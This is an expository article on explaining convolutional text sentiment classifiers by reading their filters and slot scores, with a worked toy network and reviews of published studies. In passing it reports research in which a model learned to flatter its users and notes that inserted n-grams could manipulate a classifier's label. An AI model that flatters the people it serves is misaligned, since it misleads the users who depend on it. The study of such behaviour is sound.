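# Describing how a convolutional sentiment classifier decides by reading its filters, layer by layer

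## What the classifier computes and what a global explanation must cover

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a piece of writing, usually a review, as favourable or unfavourable. One kind, the convolutional neural network for text (text CNN), uses filters, which are small blocks of learned weights that slide along the text and score each short run of neighbouring words. Researchers first developed convolutional networks for images. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) tested a very simple version for text, with one layer of filters on top of ready-made word representations, and improved on the best published results in four of seven tasks.

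Anyone with the trained weights can compute a text CNN's answer for a given review, but it is much harder to tell from the weights which phrases generally determine its answers or what kind of review it will get wrong. Explaining the classifier by its filters means translating the weights into statements about words and phrases that hold for every review, then testing whether those statements are true of the network. This section describes the network's exact arithmetic first because the translation depends on it.

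### From words to a label

A lookup table turns each word of the text into its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word in the network. The embeddings usually come from a separate model trained on a large body of unlabelled text, which gives similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts. The designer can then freeze the embeddings or let training on reviews adjust them, and this choice matters for reading the filters later. Kim trained a network with both versions on SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good" in the frozen version and "terrible" in the adjusted one. "Good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts, so a network with frozen embeddings can tell them apart only by whatever small differences remain between their embeddings.

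An n-gram is a run of n neighbouring words. A filter of width ℓ scores n-grams of exactly ℓ words and has one slot for each word position, a slot being a list of weights as long as an embedding. The slot score is the inner product of the two lists: multiply the first number of the embedding by the first weight, the second by the second and so on, then add the products. The score of filter j for the n-gram that begins at word i is the sum of its slot scores plus a constant, the bias:

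$$F_{ij} = \langle \mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{f}_j(1)\rangle + \langle \mathbf{w}_{i+1}, \mathbf{f}_j(2)\rangle + \dots + \langle \mathbf{w}_{i+\ell-1}, \mathbf{f}_j(\ell)\rangle + b_j$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the embedding of the i-th word, $\mathbf{f}_j(s)$ is slot s of the filter and $b_j$ is the bias. The weights stay the same as the filter moves, so a phrase gets the same score wherever it appears in the text. Because the score is a sum, no word can change the slot score of its neighbour. A "not" in front of "great" can lower the total, but "great" still contributes the same amount in that slot.

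A text of N words yields N − ℓ + 1 scores per filter. Global max-pooling keeps only the highest of them, and the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves the others alone. What remains is one number per filter, the pooled value:

$$p_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\max_i F_{ij}\big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

Kim's formula applies the non-linear step before taking the maximum, while *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) applies it after. The pooled value is the same because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. The later layers have no access to where the highest-scoring n-gram appeared, how often it occurred, or which n-gram came second. Even if nothing in the review resembles what a filter scores highly, some n-gram still has the highest score and may pass a small positive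 value to the later layers. Jacovi and colleagues therefore gave each filter a threshold and disregard pooled values below it.

Local pooling discards less information. It cuts the row of scores into short stretches, for instance of two positions each, and keeps the highest score in each. With stretches of two, the result is a row half as long, in which early and late parts of the review remain distinct. A second layer of filters can slide along this row just as the first layer slid along the embeddings.

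The simplest output layer is linear. It multiplies each pooled value by one weight per class and adds up:

$$o_{\text{pos}} = \sum_j W_{\text{pos},j}\,p_j, \qquad o_{\text{neg}} = \sum_j W_{\text{neg},j}\,p_j$$

A softmax function then converts the two totals into probabilities without changing which is larger. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so each filter effectively has a single output weight $v_j = W_{\text{pos},j} - W_{\text{neg},j}$. The network classifies the text as positive when $\sum_j v_j p_j$ exceeds zero (some networks also add a constant to this sum).

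### A classifier small enough to compute by hand

An invented example shows all of this at a size that fits on a page. Its vocabulary has six words, and each embedding has two numbers:

| Word | Embedding |
|---|---|
| great | (2, 0) |
| dull | (−2, 0) |
| very | (0.5, 0) |
| not | (0, 2) |
| the, film | (0, 0) |

The first number in each word's vector roughly measures approval, and the second is nonzero only for "not". Three filters, A, B and C, each of width 2 and without bias, slide along the text. After global max-pooling and ReLU, the output layer subtracts the values from B and C from the value from A, and the label is "positive" if the result exceeds 0.

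| Filter | First slot | Second slot | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, −1.5) | (1, 0) | +1 |
| B | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 |

Take "the very great film". It contains three two-word n-grams. For "very great", filter A's first slot gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and its second slot gives 1 × 2 = 2, which makes 2.25. The full set of scores is:

| N-gram | A | B | C |
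|---|---|---|---|
| the very | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| very great | 2.25 | 1 | −2 |
| great film | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Pooled value** | **2.25** | **1** | **0** |

The sum is 2.25 − 1 − 0 = 1.25, so the label is positive. "The film not great" comes out differently:

| N-gram | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| the film | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| film not | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not great | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| **Pooled value** | **0** | **3** | **0** |

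In filter A, "not" scores −3 in the first slot and "great" scores 2 in the second, so the n-gram's score is below zero and A outputs 0. In filter B, "not" scores 2 and "great" scores 1, so B outputs 3. The sum is 0 − 3 − 0 = −3, and the label is negative. Filter C outputs 0 for both texts because, among these six words, only "dull" in the second slot has a positive score in C. For "the dull film", C outputs 2 and A and B output 0, so the total is −2.

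Even here, calling B the negation filter can mislead. B scores "not great" highest in these examples, but it also gives 1 to "very great", which contains no negation, because "great" is in its second slot. B therefore takes one point away from a plainly favourable review, and the label stays positive only because A contributes more than twice as much.

### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for a single prediction. For "the film not great" it would point to the pair "not great" and perhaps to filter B. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, contrast this with a global explanation, which describes the trained model independently of any specific prediction. Jacovi and colleagues draw the same line between prediction interpretability and model interpretability. A local explanation is easier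 to produce and often all that a user needs, for example to see why one review went to the complaints department. But it doesn't show what the network would have done with "not very great", where the two decisive words no longer share an n-gram. The toy classifier labels this phrase correctly only because a tie counts as negative. Filter A scores 2.25 on "very great", and filter B scores the same on "not very", 2 plus 0.25 for "very" in the second slot, so the two cancel. Even thousands of local explanations would cover only the reviews they were collected from.

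A global explanation has to state which words or phrases raise or lower each filter's score and which class the filter supports. It also has to give the rule by which the network combines the evidence, including how much each filter counts and what happens when there is no evidence. A fair attempt for the toy classifier would run as follows. Filter A scores "great" highly, slightly more so after "very", and supports the positive label unless "not" comes directly before "great". Filter B responds mainly to "not" and more weakly to "great", and supports the negative label. Filter C responds to "dull" as the second word of a pair and also supports the negative label. The network takes each filter's best score, subtracts B's and C's from A's, and answers "positive" only if the result is above 0. For "the film", which expresses no opinion, the result is 0, so the answer is "negative".

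Jacovi and colleagues proposed a concrete form for such a description. For every filter, they list the class that its strong signals contribute to, a threshold, figures for how informative the filter is above that threshold, and the families of phrases it responds to. Each family comes with its top n-grams, their slot scores, and its negative n-grams, which are near-copies in which a changed word lowers the score below the threshold. This form describes what each filter detects in great detail, but it gives less detail about how the network combines the evidence, since two filters may have the same class label even though one has ten times the output weight of the other. In a network with a linear output, printing $v_j$ next to the class easily fixes this. Whether other networks have anything comparable depends on their architecture, and two published designs show the range.

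### Two reference networks

**Network (a)**, which Kim introduced and Jacovi and colleagues studied, has one convolutional layer, global max-pooling and a linear output. The toy classifier is a small version of it. Kim used embeddings of 300 numbers and 100 filters for each of the widths 3, 4 and 5, so max-pooling reduced a sentence of any length to 300 values. Jacovi and colleagues used smaller networks, with trainable embeddings of 50 numbers, widths of 2, 3 and 4, and 10 or 50 filters. They trained them on short movie reviews, Amazon electronics reviews and Yelp business reviews.

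In network (a), each filter supports the same class in every review. Raising its pooled value by 1 always changes the deciding sum by $v_j$, whatever the other filters' values are. Jacovi and colleagues therefore define a filter's class identity as the class that its output weight supports most.

**Network (b)** comes from Marzban and Crick (2020), in *Interpreting convolutional networks trained on textual data*. They trained it on the IMDb collection of about 50,000 movie reviews, half of them positive and half negative, and set out explicitly to explain the logic of the whole model layer by layer. It has two convolutional layers, both with filters of width 5, and local pooling by 2 after each:

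| Layer | Output per review | Weights, including biases |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 250 words | 0 |
| Embedding (fixed) | 250 × 100 | 2,336,400 |
| First convolution, 32 filters | 246 × 32 | 16,032 |
| Local pooling | 123 × 32 | 0 |
| Second convolution, 16 filters | 119 × 16 | 2,576 |
| Local pooling | 59 × 16 | 0 |
| Flattening | 944 | 0 |
| Dense layer | 128 | 120,960 |
| Output | 1 | 129 |

Each row follows from the one before it. A filter of width 5 fits into 250 words at 246 positions, pooling by 2 halves that to 123, and so on down to 59 positions with 16 values each. Flattening lays these positions end to end, which gives 944 numbers. The dense layer connects all of them to each of its 128 units, applies ReLU, and passes the results to one output. Each second-layer filter slides over the pooled scores of the first layer, not over words, so each of its slots holds 32 weights, one for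 every first-layer filter. The layer sizes give it a receptive field of 14, which is the number of input words that can affect one of its scores.

For a second-layer filter in network (b) there is no counterpart to $v_j$. Write $h_{t,j}$ for the value that filter j passes on at position t after pooling. The quantity that decides the label is then

$$z = c + \sum_{k=1}^{128} a_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(e_k + \sum_{t=1}^{59}\sum_{j=1}^{16} V_{k,t,j}\,h_{t,j}\Big)$$

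where $V$ holds the weights of the dense layer, $a_k$ is the output weight of dense unit k, and $e_k$ and $c$ are biases. A sigmoid function squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1, and by the usual convention the label is positive if z exceeds 0. Filter j appears in this formula with 59 × 128 = 7,552 weights. Some of the multiplicity comes from position: nothing forces the weights for position 3 to agree with those for position 50, so the same pattern may count in favour of a film near the start of a review and against it near the end.

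Without the ReLU in the dense layer, a filter's effect would vary only with position. Its 128 weights at each position would collapse into one, giving a fixed profile of 59 output weights that one could plot. The ReLU prevents this because a dense unit contributes only when its total is above zero, which depends on everything else in the review. As an invented example, suppose two features x and y feed two dense units, ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(x + y − 2), with output weights +1 and −2. Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if y is 0, but lowers it by 2 if y is 2, so which class x supports depends on y. First-layer filters are even further removed from the output, since they reach the dense layer only through the 16 filters above them.

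Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that non-linear layers make each feature's contribution to each class much harder to determine. In 2019, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni left that method out of their comparison because their network had a hidden layer of 150 ReLU units before the output. Position was not an obstacle, since the network used global max-pooling. They instead computed how much the output for a class changes when one pooled value changes slightly, which gives an effect for each filter in each review. This explanation is local, whereas network (a) allows a global one.

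Network (b) also shows that a global explanation has to include what happens before the first layer. Marzban and Crick removed punctuation, numbers, words missing from an English dictionary, and stop-words (very common words that many text programs discard), so five neighbouring words in the network's input may have been far apart in the original review. They then cut longer reviews to 250 words and padded shorter ones with zeros. They used NLTK, a common language-processing toolkit whose standard English stop-word list contains both "not" and "very". If they applied that list unchanged, no filter in network (b) could respond to "not great" as the toy classifier does, and it would be wrong to describe any filter as detecting "not", whatever its weights.

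### Where text CNNs stand today

Transformers are now more accurate than text CNNs. In a transformer, the representation of each word can draw on every other word in the text, and the network comes pre-trained on very large collections of writing. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022), a review since extended to methods published up to May 2026, gives text CNNs an accuracy of 77.75 to 81.5% on short movie reviews. The base-size transformers BERT and DeBERTa reach 86.6 and 90.0% after further training on the task, and the large language model GPT-3.5 reaches about 89 to 92% with 16 examples per class in its prompt. The gap is approximate, because the CNN figures come from older papers and Kim's 81.5% rests on cross-validation, but no plausible correction would close it.

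For the full-length IMDb reviews, *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports 95.1% accuracy for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, while network (b) reached 83.19%. A much simpler linear classifier, using weighted counts of words and short phrases, also did better, reaching 89.6% in *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (Shanto, Yadav and colleagues, 2026). The splits into training and test data differ, and Marzban and Crick wanted an explanation rather than record accuracy. Still, accuracy is not a reason to choose network (b) today, and the linear classifier would also be easier to explain.

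People still use small models mostly because they are fast and need little compute. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) compares a large language model with a word-counting method even simpler than a CNN. On Amazon reviews, the language model scored 97.8% at about 13 seconds per review, and the word-counting method scored 88.2% at 0.06 milliseconds. In *Qwen TextCNN and BERT models for enhanced multilabel news classification*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2025) considered text CNNs for a Chinese car-news app, where slow responses lose readers. They concluded that BERT was better at assigning several topics on balanced data and the text CNN was better at yes-or-no decisions. I would not rely on the second finding, because BERT scored zero on the catch-all category in one of their comparisons, which looks more like a fault in training than a limit of the model.

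Other recent uses are similarly modest. *Multi-feature fusion-based consumer perceived risk prediction and its interpretability study* (January 2025) uses a text CNN, trained on 103,545 labels from keyword rules, to label the sentiment of customer reviews. *IDInit* (2025) uses one on SST-2 to quickly test a new way of setting a network's starting weights. The review-labelling network combines global max-pooling with two fully connected layers. If the first of these layers applies a non-linear function, as such layers normally do, the network's filters have no fixed output weights either, and describing it requires the methods that suit network (b).

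## Reading first-layer filters word by word

The weights of a first-layer filter mean nothing by themselves, but the filter's only inputs are word embeddings, and the trained network has one fixed embedding for each word in its vocabulary. Anyone with the model can therefore calculate in advance how each filter responds to each word. This turns the weights into lists of words, the natural starting point for describing the classifier.

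### Splitting a filter into slots

Apart from the bias, a filter's score is the sum of its slot scores. The network computes it in one pass over all ℓ × d weights, where d is the length of an embedding, and grouping the products by word recovers the slots:

$$\sum_{r=1}^{\ell d} u_r f_r \;=\; \sum_{s=1}^{\ell}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{i+s-1,k}\, f(s)_k\Big) \;=\; \sum_{s=1}^{\ell} \langle \mathbf{w}_{i+s-1}, \mathbf{f}(s)\rangle$$

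Here u is the concatenated embeddings of the n-gram that starts at word i, and f is the filter flattened in the same order. The bracket contains the d products for one word. Jacovi and colleagues leave out the bias at this stage because it adds the same constant to every n-gram's score and can't change which one scores highest. The bias matters again once ReLU compares the total with zero.

Reading a first-layer filter word by word means splitting it into its slots, computing the inner product of each slot with every word's embedding, and listing the highest- and lowest-scoring words for each slot. This uses the embeddings from after training, since training may have changed them. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg published code that does this and writes each filter's lists to a file.

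The vocabulary should include the padding and unknown-word markers, because they have embeddings too. In a small model that Jacovi and colleagues trained on electronics reviews, one filter's best n-gram in a favourable review was two padding markers followed by "my". The padding markers contributed 0.7 and 1.65, and "my" contributed 0.16.

Network (b) has 23,364 embeddings and 32 filters with five slots each, which makes about 3.7 million slot scores (own calculation). A laptop can compute them in about a second, but reading them takes far longer. Kim's network has 1,200 slots, so listing only the ten highest and ten lowest words for each would produce 24,000 entries.

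For the toy classifier, the whole table is small enough to print:

| Word | A, first slot | A, second slot | B, first slot | B, second slot | C, first slot | C, second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| very | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| the, film | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| not | −3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding two numbers from the table gives filter A's score for any pair of words, including the 2.25 for "very great" and the −1 for "not great" from the worked example. The lowest-scoring words matter as much as the highest, because someone who printed only the highest would see "great" in both of A's slots and miss the −3 for "not".

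This table is exact. Together with the biases and output weights, it determines the label of every text written with these six words, so one could discard the embeddings and filters. Information is lost only when someone shortens the table to a few words per slot.

### What a sum cannot express

Because the slot scores add up, some patterns are out of reach for any single filter, however long it trains. Write $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the slot scores of a filter of width 2 and b for its bias. Then

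$$\text{score(not great)} + \text{score(the dull)} = a_1(\text{not}) + a_2(\text{great}) + a_1(\text{the}) + a_2(\text{dull}) + 2b$$

$$\text{score(not dull)} + \text{score(the great)} = a_1(\text{not}) + a_2(\text{dull}) + a_1(\text{the}) + a_2(\text{great}) + 2b$$

The right-hand sides contain the same terms, so the two totals are equal. In filter A both are −3, since −1 − 2 = −5 + 2. The proof doesn't depend on the particular weights or embeddings. It also holds for wider filters as long as the words in the other slots stay the same.

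Suppose now that someone wants one filter to detect approval. It would have to give "the great" and "not dull" at least some cut-off t, and keep "not great" and "the dull" below t. The approving pairs would then add up to at least 2t and the disapproving pairs to less than 2t, which contradicts the equality. Rearranging the same equation shows why:

$$\text{score(not great)} - \text{score(the great)} = \text{score(not dull)} - \text{score(the dull)} = a_1(\text{not}) - a_1(\text{the})$$

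Replacing "the" with "not" changes a filter's score by a fixed amount, whatever word comes next. If "not" lowers the score for "great", it lowers the score for "dull" by the same amount. A filter can therefore suppress a negated phrase, but it cannot reverse polarity in both directions. Intensifiers have the same limitation. In filter A, "very" adds 0.25 to both "great" and "dull". This is harmless here because "very dull" still scores −1.75, which ReLU sets to zero.

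The toy classifier runs straight into the problem:

| Text | A | B | C | A − B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the film dull | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| the film not dull | 0 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| the film not great | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

The classifier rates "the film not dull" as negative, and more strongly so than "the film dull". In filter C, "dull" contributes its full 2 points because "not" scores 0 in the first slot. Filter B adds another point toward negative, because "not" scores 2 and "dull" scores −1. Filter A outputs 0, so nothing offsets these points.

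One can find this fault without running the classifier. Only filter A supports the positive label. It gives "not" −3 in its first slot and no word more than 2 in its second, so every pair that begins with "not" scores below zero. Filter B gives every such pair at least 1.

The limit applies to a single filter, and a network with enough filters can get around it. Giving "not" a strongly negative score in C's first slot would stop C from responding to "not dull", just as A does not respond to "not great", but this would only remove evidence against the film. To count "not dull" in the film's favour, the toy network needs another filter, D, with slots (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and a bias of −2. "Not" scores 2 in the first slot and "dull" scores 2 in the second, and the bias cancels either score alone. Among all pairs of the six words, only "not dull" gets a positive score, which is 2. With an output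 weight of +2, D raises the total for "the film not dull" from −3 to +1 and leaves "the film not great" at −3. In a real network, one would look in the table for filters like D, with an output weight that favours the positive class, a high score for "not" in one slot and high scores for words like "boring" in the next.

The scores that Jacovi and colleagues published for one trained filter show the same rigidity. The filter responds to praise in electronics reviews and scores "is extremely useful" at 9.5. In the second slot, "not" scores −3.4 whether the next word is "pleased", "useful", "good" or "satisfied". In the third slot, "limited" scores −2.8, but "is extremely limited" still totals 2.74. The slot scores for "is not limited" add up to −3.9 (own calculation). Although the filter scores praise highest, it therefore scores this mild compliment far below the complaint. This filter can't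 count "not limited" as favorable, though another filter in the network may.

Transformers can combine the two words before scoring them. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Language Models Process Negation* that negation doesn't fit the usual account, in which each word adds its own evidence to the answer. Given a prompt like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a language model could promote animals in general and suppress amphibians. It could also construct a joint representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes mammals directly. Zhou and colleagues found both mechanisms in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and construction was the more important. In these terms, filter A can only suppress, while filter D does a very small amount of construction because its bias makes it depend on both words.

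A model can have the mechanism and still answer wrongly. Six open models preferred the correct answer on only 45 to 58% of Zhou and colleagues' negated prompts, compared with 92 to 97% without the negation. Later attention layers caused some of the errors by promoting words that usually go with the negated one, and disabling those layers raised the scores to between 64 and 69%.

### What the lists contain in practice

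Libovický (2019), in *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules*, extracted the highest-scoring words from networks trained on IMDb reviews, with up to 500 filters for each width from 1 to 5. The architecture is close to network (a), and the best model reached 89% accuracy. A filter of width 1 has a single slot, so its word list describes it completely. The top words for one such filter were "perfect", "brilliant" and "innocent", and for another they were "1", "pointless" and "incoherent". The "1" makes sense because IMDb users rate films out of ten. (Libovický prints a positive output weight for this second filter, but a minus sign is probably missing.) Network (b) could not have learned to use numeric ratings because Marzban and Crick removed all numbers beforehand.

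Wider filters are harder to interpret. Libovický gives this example of width 3, which supports the negative class:

| Slot | Highest-scoring words |
|---|---|
| First | yawn (7.5), incoherent (6.3), ludicrous (6.1) |
| Second | disappointing (4.3), acquit (4.2), appalled (4.2) |
| Third | heather (7.4), boredom (5.9), pasolini (5.1) |

Most of these words fit a bad review, but "heather" and "pasolini" are names, and the list does not show why they score so highly. "Acquit" is also odd. The three slots do not form a phrase when read across.

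To see whether this was typical, Libovický labelled each extracted word with its most frequent part of speech in a hand-annotated collection of English web text. Adjectives fell from 46.1% of the words at width 1 to 30.7% at width 5, while nouns rose from 14.6% to 24.6% and proper nouns from 1.1% to 8.5%. The shift towards names suggests that large networks detect the names of particular films and people as well as words of opinion. Libovický's formula joins filters of all widths up to the stated one, so the width 5 figures may include words from narrower filters. If they do, the change in the widest filters alone would be larger.

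Function words, the small remaining category, fell from 4.4% to 2.6%. Libovický concluded that the wide filters probably don't capture more complex phrases, reasoning that phrases need function words to hold them together. This evidence is weaker than it seems because he extracted only the highest-scoring words. The trained filter that gives "not" a score of −3.4 depends heavily on a function word, but "not" would never appear in a list of its highest-scoring words.

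Libovický also compared the extracted words with a published opinion lexicon of about 4,800 negative and 2,000 positive words. Around 60% of them were in it, whichever network they came from. For these, he predicted each word's lexicon label from the sign of the filter's output weight, and over 99% of the predictions were right in both classes. This strongly supports reading filters through their top words, at least for the direction of ordinary opinion words. The comparison doesn't cover the other 40%, which must include most of the names and numbers. A check on single words also can't detect errors in how words combine. In the toy classifier, it would flag "great" in the second slot of filter B, which supports the negative label, but it would miss the error on "not dull". Libovický then rebuilt the whole classifier as explicit rules from the extracted words, which is a more demanding test.

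### Real and possible n-grams

Because the word scores are additive, the n-gram that a filter scores highest consists of the top word from each slot, in order. For Libovický's width-3 filter, this is "yawn disappointing heather", which scores 19.2 before any bias and has probably never appeared in a review.

Jacovi and colleagues measured how much this matters. They compared each filter's best possible n-gram, made from any words in the vocabulary, with the best one that actually occurs in a large body of text. In their model for electronics reviews, the best real n-gram scored 30% less on average. Among the nine filters whose scores they print, the gap runs from 18 to 40% (own calculation). Real n-grams almost never had high scores in all slots at once. One filter looks like this:

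| N-gram | First slot | Second slot | Third slot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| still working perfect | 1.58 | 1.22 | 3.62 | 6.42 |
| isolation proves invaluable | 0.39 | 1.03 | 4.19 | 5.61 |
| works as good | 1.91 | 1.45 | 2.08 | 5.44 |
| still holding strong | 1.58 | 1.81 | 1.98 | 5.37 |
| **Best possible:** saves delight invaluable | 2.52 | 2.29 | 4.19 | 9.00 |

Judging by the real n-grams, the filter responds to products that work well and keep working. The word lists are much less clear. The seven highest-scoring words in the first slot are "saves", "crt", "beginner", "mics", "genius", "final" and "works". In the second slot, "dhcp", a networking protocol, ranks fourth, and in the third, "cm" scores 3.61, almost the same as "perfect". Only four of the 21 top words across the three slots appear in their own slot in any of the seven best real n-grams. The lists also omit "still", which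 begins four of those seven n-grams but scores 1.58, too low for the top seven words.

Jacovi and colleagues explain words like "crt" by the way max-pooling works. If "crt" rarely appears in the first slot next to words that score well in the other slots, an n-gram containing it will rarely have the highest score in a review. Max-pooling discards the lower scores, so they don't affect the output. They don't affect training either, because corrections reach only the highest-scoring n-gram. The score of "crt" in that slot is therefore close to random, and training does little to lower it. Jacovi and colleagues suggest two further reasons why real n-grams score low in some slots. A filter may respond to several families of phrases that rely on different slots, and a slot may serve mainly to rule out certain words.

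So a list of top words can mislead even though every number in it is correct. It shows how the filter would score any sequence of words, but readers naturally take it to show what the filter picks out of reviews. Jacovi and colleagues note that someone could exploit this difference by inserting a few seemingly random n-grams into a text, which could drive filters far beyond their normal range and change the label. Knowing about "saves delight invaluable" is therefore useful to someone worried about manipulated reviews, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what usually decides the label.

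The same difficulty arises in language models. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) interpret single neurons by taking the inner product of their weights with a vector for each token (a word or part of a word). As a baseline, they divided a neuron's highest-scoring tokens into successive batches of 50 and had a language model describe each batch. Given a text that activated the neuron, another model picked the right description from five options 4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their own method, which first rotates the weights until a few tokens stand out clearly from the rest, reached 55 to 60% on the same layers. The baseline was tested on only 20 neurons. A text CNN is also an easier case because its first-layer filters receive the word embeddings directly, not a mixture of everything earlier in the text.

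Avrahamy and colleagues also had to exclude "glitch tokens", whose embeddings are barely trained and have extreme norms. As with "crt", training has hardly shaped their scores, but here the cause is that an embedding with a very large norm gives large inner products with almost any weights. In a text CNN, such words can be found by listing the embedding norms. The scores of rare words may be unreliable in any case, and the code from Jacovi and colleagues can replace these words with the unknown-word marker before training.

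Another remedy is to use a stricter test for including a word in the description. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the weights of transcoders, which are add-on networks that imitate one layer of a language model using units that are rarely active. They keep a token only if its score is at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, depending on the model. Then they run the model and drop the token if the unit doesn't respond to it. Only 25 to 59% of units, depending on the model, had a description that passed.

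The outlier rule also applies to text CNNs. If no word stands out in a slot, it is better to leave the slot undescribed than to list ten arbitrary words. The second check has to change, because running a filter on "crt" alone would only reproduce the slot score already computed. The check must instead use real n-grams that contain the word and test whether max-pooling ever selects them.

The last step is to name each list, for example "praise for reliability", and expectations can easily bias the choice. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as plain text. From the last layer of a network trained on a well-known set of photographs, the model correctly identified which outputs belonged together. When Ahmed rearranged the order of the classes, it still found the right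 group of outputs, but it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted because it relied on the usual order.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, saw something similar when he gave Claude the middle layers of three small language models without their embeddings. Claude named English as the training language in all 15 runs, although one model had learned from Python code and another from romanised Japanese. In a different task, Kundu supplied the embeddings and vocabulary, and in all six runs Claude identified which of two models had learned to flatter its users. The tasks differ too much to credit the embeddings alone, but they plausibly helped.

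In a text CNN, the embedding table ties the weights to actual words, so there is much less to guess. This depends on numbering the vocabulary correctly. If the numbering is off by one, the slot scores stay the same but every word attached to them is wrong, and a reader looking for a theme may still find one. Scoring a few reviews by hand from the table and comparing the totals with the network's output is a useful check before reading further.

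## Ranking the vocabulary by the first layer's weights

The full table of slot scores for network (b) is too large to read. Marzban and Crick condensed the first layer into one importance score per word, meant to show how much the word matters to the whole model. They trained new networks on only the highest-scoring words, and 5% of the vocabulary was enough to come within a point of the original accuracy. But the score is a weighted length of the word's embedding, so the result may have less to do with the filters than it seems.

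### What the score adds up

To score a word, multiply each number in its embedding by the weight that meets it in a slot, drop any minus sign, and add up the products over all dimensions, slots and filters:

$$\text{importance}(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_{j}\sum_{s}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \big|\,w_k\, f_j(s)_k\,\big|$$

In network (b) this means 16,000 products per word, from 32 filters with five slots of 100 weights each. The absolute value of a product equals the product of the absolute values, so $|w_k|$ can move outside the sums over filters and slots:

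$$\text{importance}(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} |w_k|\, c_k, \qquad c_k = \sum_j\sum_s |f_j(s)_k|$$

The constant $c_k$ is the total absolute weight of the first layer on dimension k. It is the same for every word, so two words can differ in importance only if their embeddings have entries of different sizes. "Length" here means the sum of the absolute entries, each weighted by $c_k$, rather than the more familiar square root of the sum of squares.

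In the toy classifier, the weights on the first dimension are 0.5 and 1 in filter A, 0.5 in B and −1 in C, so $c_1$ = 3. On the second dimension they are −1.5 in A and 1 in B, so $c_2$ = 2.5. "Great" and "dull" both score 2 × 3 = 6, "not" scores 2 × 2.5 = 5, "very" scores 1.5, and "the" and "film" score 0. This order is reasonable, but the clearest word of praise and the clearest word of criticism have the same score. The score has no sign, so it can't show which label a word supports.

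Marzban and Crick describe the formula as the "sum of activations" that a word causes in all filters. However, a filter adds the products with their signs, so positive and negative ones can cancel, while the formula discards the signs. Take a word with the embedding (3, 1) and the first slot of filter A, (0.5, −1.5). The products are 1.5 and −1.5, so the slot score is 0, but the word gets 3 points of importance from this slot. A word with the embedding (3, −1) also gets 3 points, but its slot score is 3 because its signs match those of the weights. The six toy words don't show this problem because none of their embeddings uses both dimensions. With 100 dimensions, cancellation is normal. If the entries and weights behaved like independent random numbers, the absolute products would add up to about eight times the size of the actual slot score (own calculation).

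The formula also ignores how the slots are arranged. Since $c_k$ is a sum over all of them, moving slots around within a filter or between filters leaves every word's importance unchanged, even though Marzban and Crick found that such shuffling lowers accuracy. The formula leaves out the biases and the later layers too, so a filter counts in full even if its bias is so negative that it never outputs anything, or if the output layer ignores it.

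The ranking can even change without any change in the network's behaviour. If we multiply all of filter B's weights by 10 and change its output weight from −1 to −0.1, the toy classifier gives the same total for every text, but $c_1$ rises to 7.5 and $c_2$ to 11.5. "Great" now scores 15 and "not" scores 23, so "not" moves from third place to first. The same rescaling works in network (b), where the second layer's weights can compensate for it.

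How much the filters influence the ranking depends on how unequal the $c_k$ are. In network (b), each $c_k$ is the sum of 160 absolute weights, so much of the variation averages out. With untrained filters, whose weights are random, the $c_k$ would differ from each other by only about 6%, and a word's importance would typically be within 1% of a fixed multiple of its plain length (own calculation, assuming normally distributed weights and embedding entries). Training could make the $c_k$ more unequal by putting more weight on dimensions related to sentiment, but Marzban and Crick don't report the $c_k$. They do remark, in the published version of the paper, that the architecture and training settings seem to have little effect on the importance of words. They give no figures, but one would expect little effect if the score mostly measured the embeddings, which stay fixed while the network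 changes.

### Training new networks on fewer words

Marzban and Crick ran two series of experiments, both with the architecture of network (b) and newly initialised weights. In the first, they kept a given share of the vocabulary, starting with the most important words, and removed all other words from the reviews. The embeddings stayed fixed.

| Share of vocabulary kept | Words | Test accuracy |
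|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23,363 | 83.19% |
| 80% | 18,691 | 83.16% |
| 50% | 11,682 | 83.14% |
| 10% | 2,337 | 83.67% |
| 5% | 1,169 | 82.53% |
| 1% | 234 | 78.16% |
| 0.5% | 117 | 74.62% |

In the second series they trained the embeddings along with the rest of the network and added two comparisons:

| Vocabulary | Words | Test accuracy | Seconds per training epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 23,363 | 85.33% | 81.6 |
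| Most important 5% | 1,169 | 84.42% | 36.3 |
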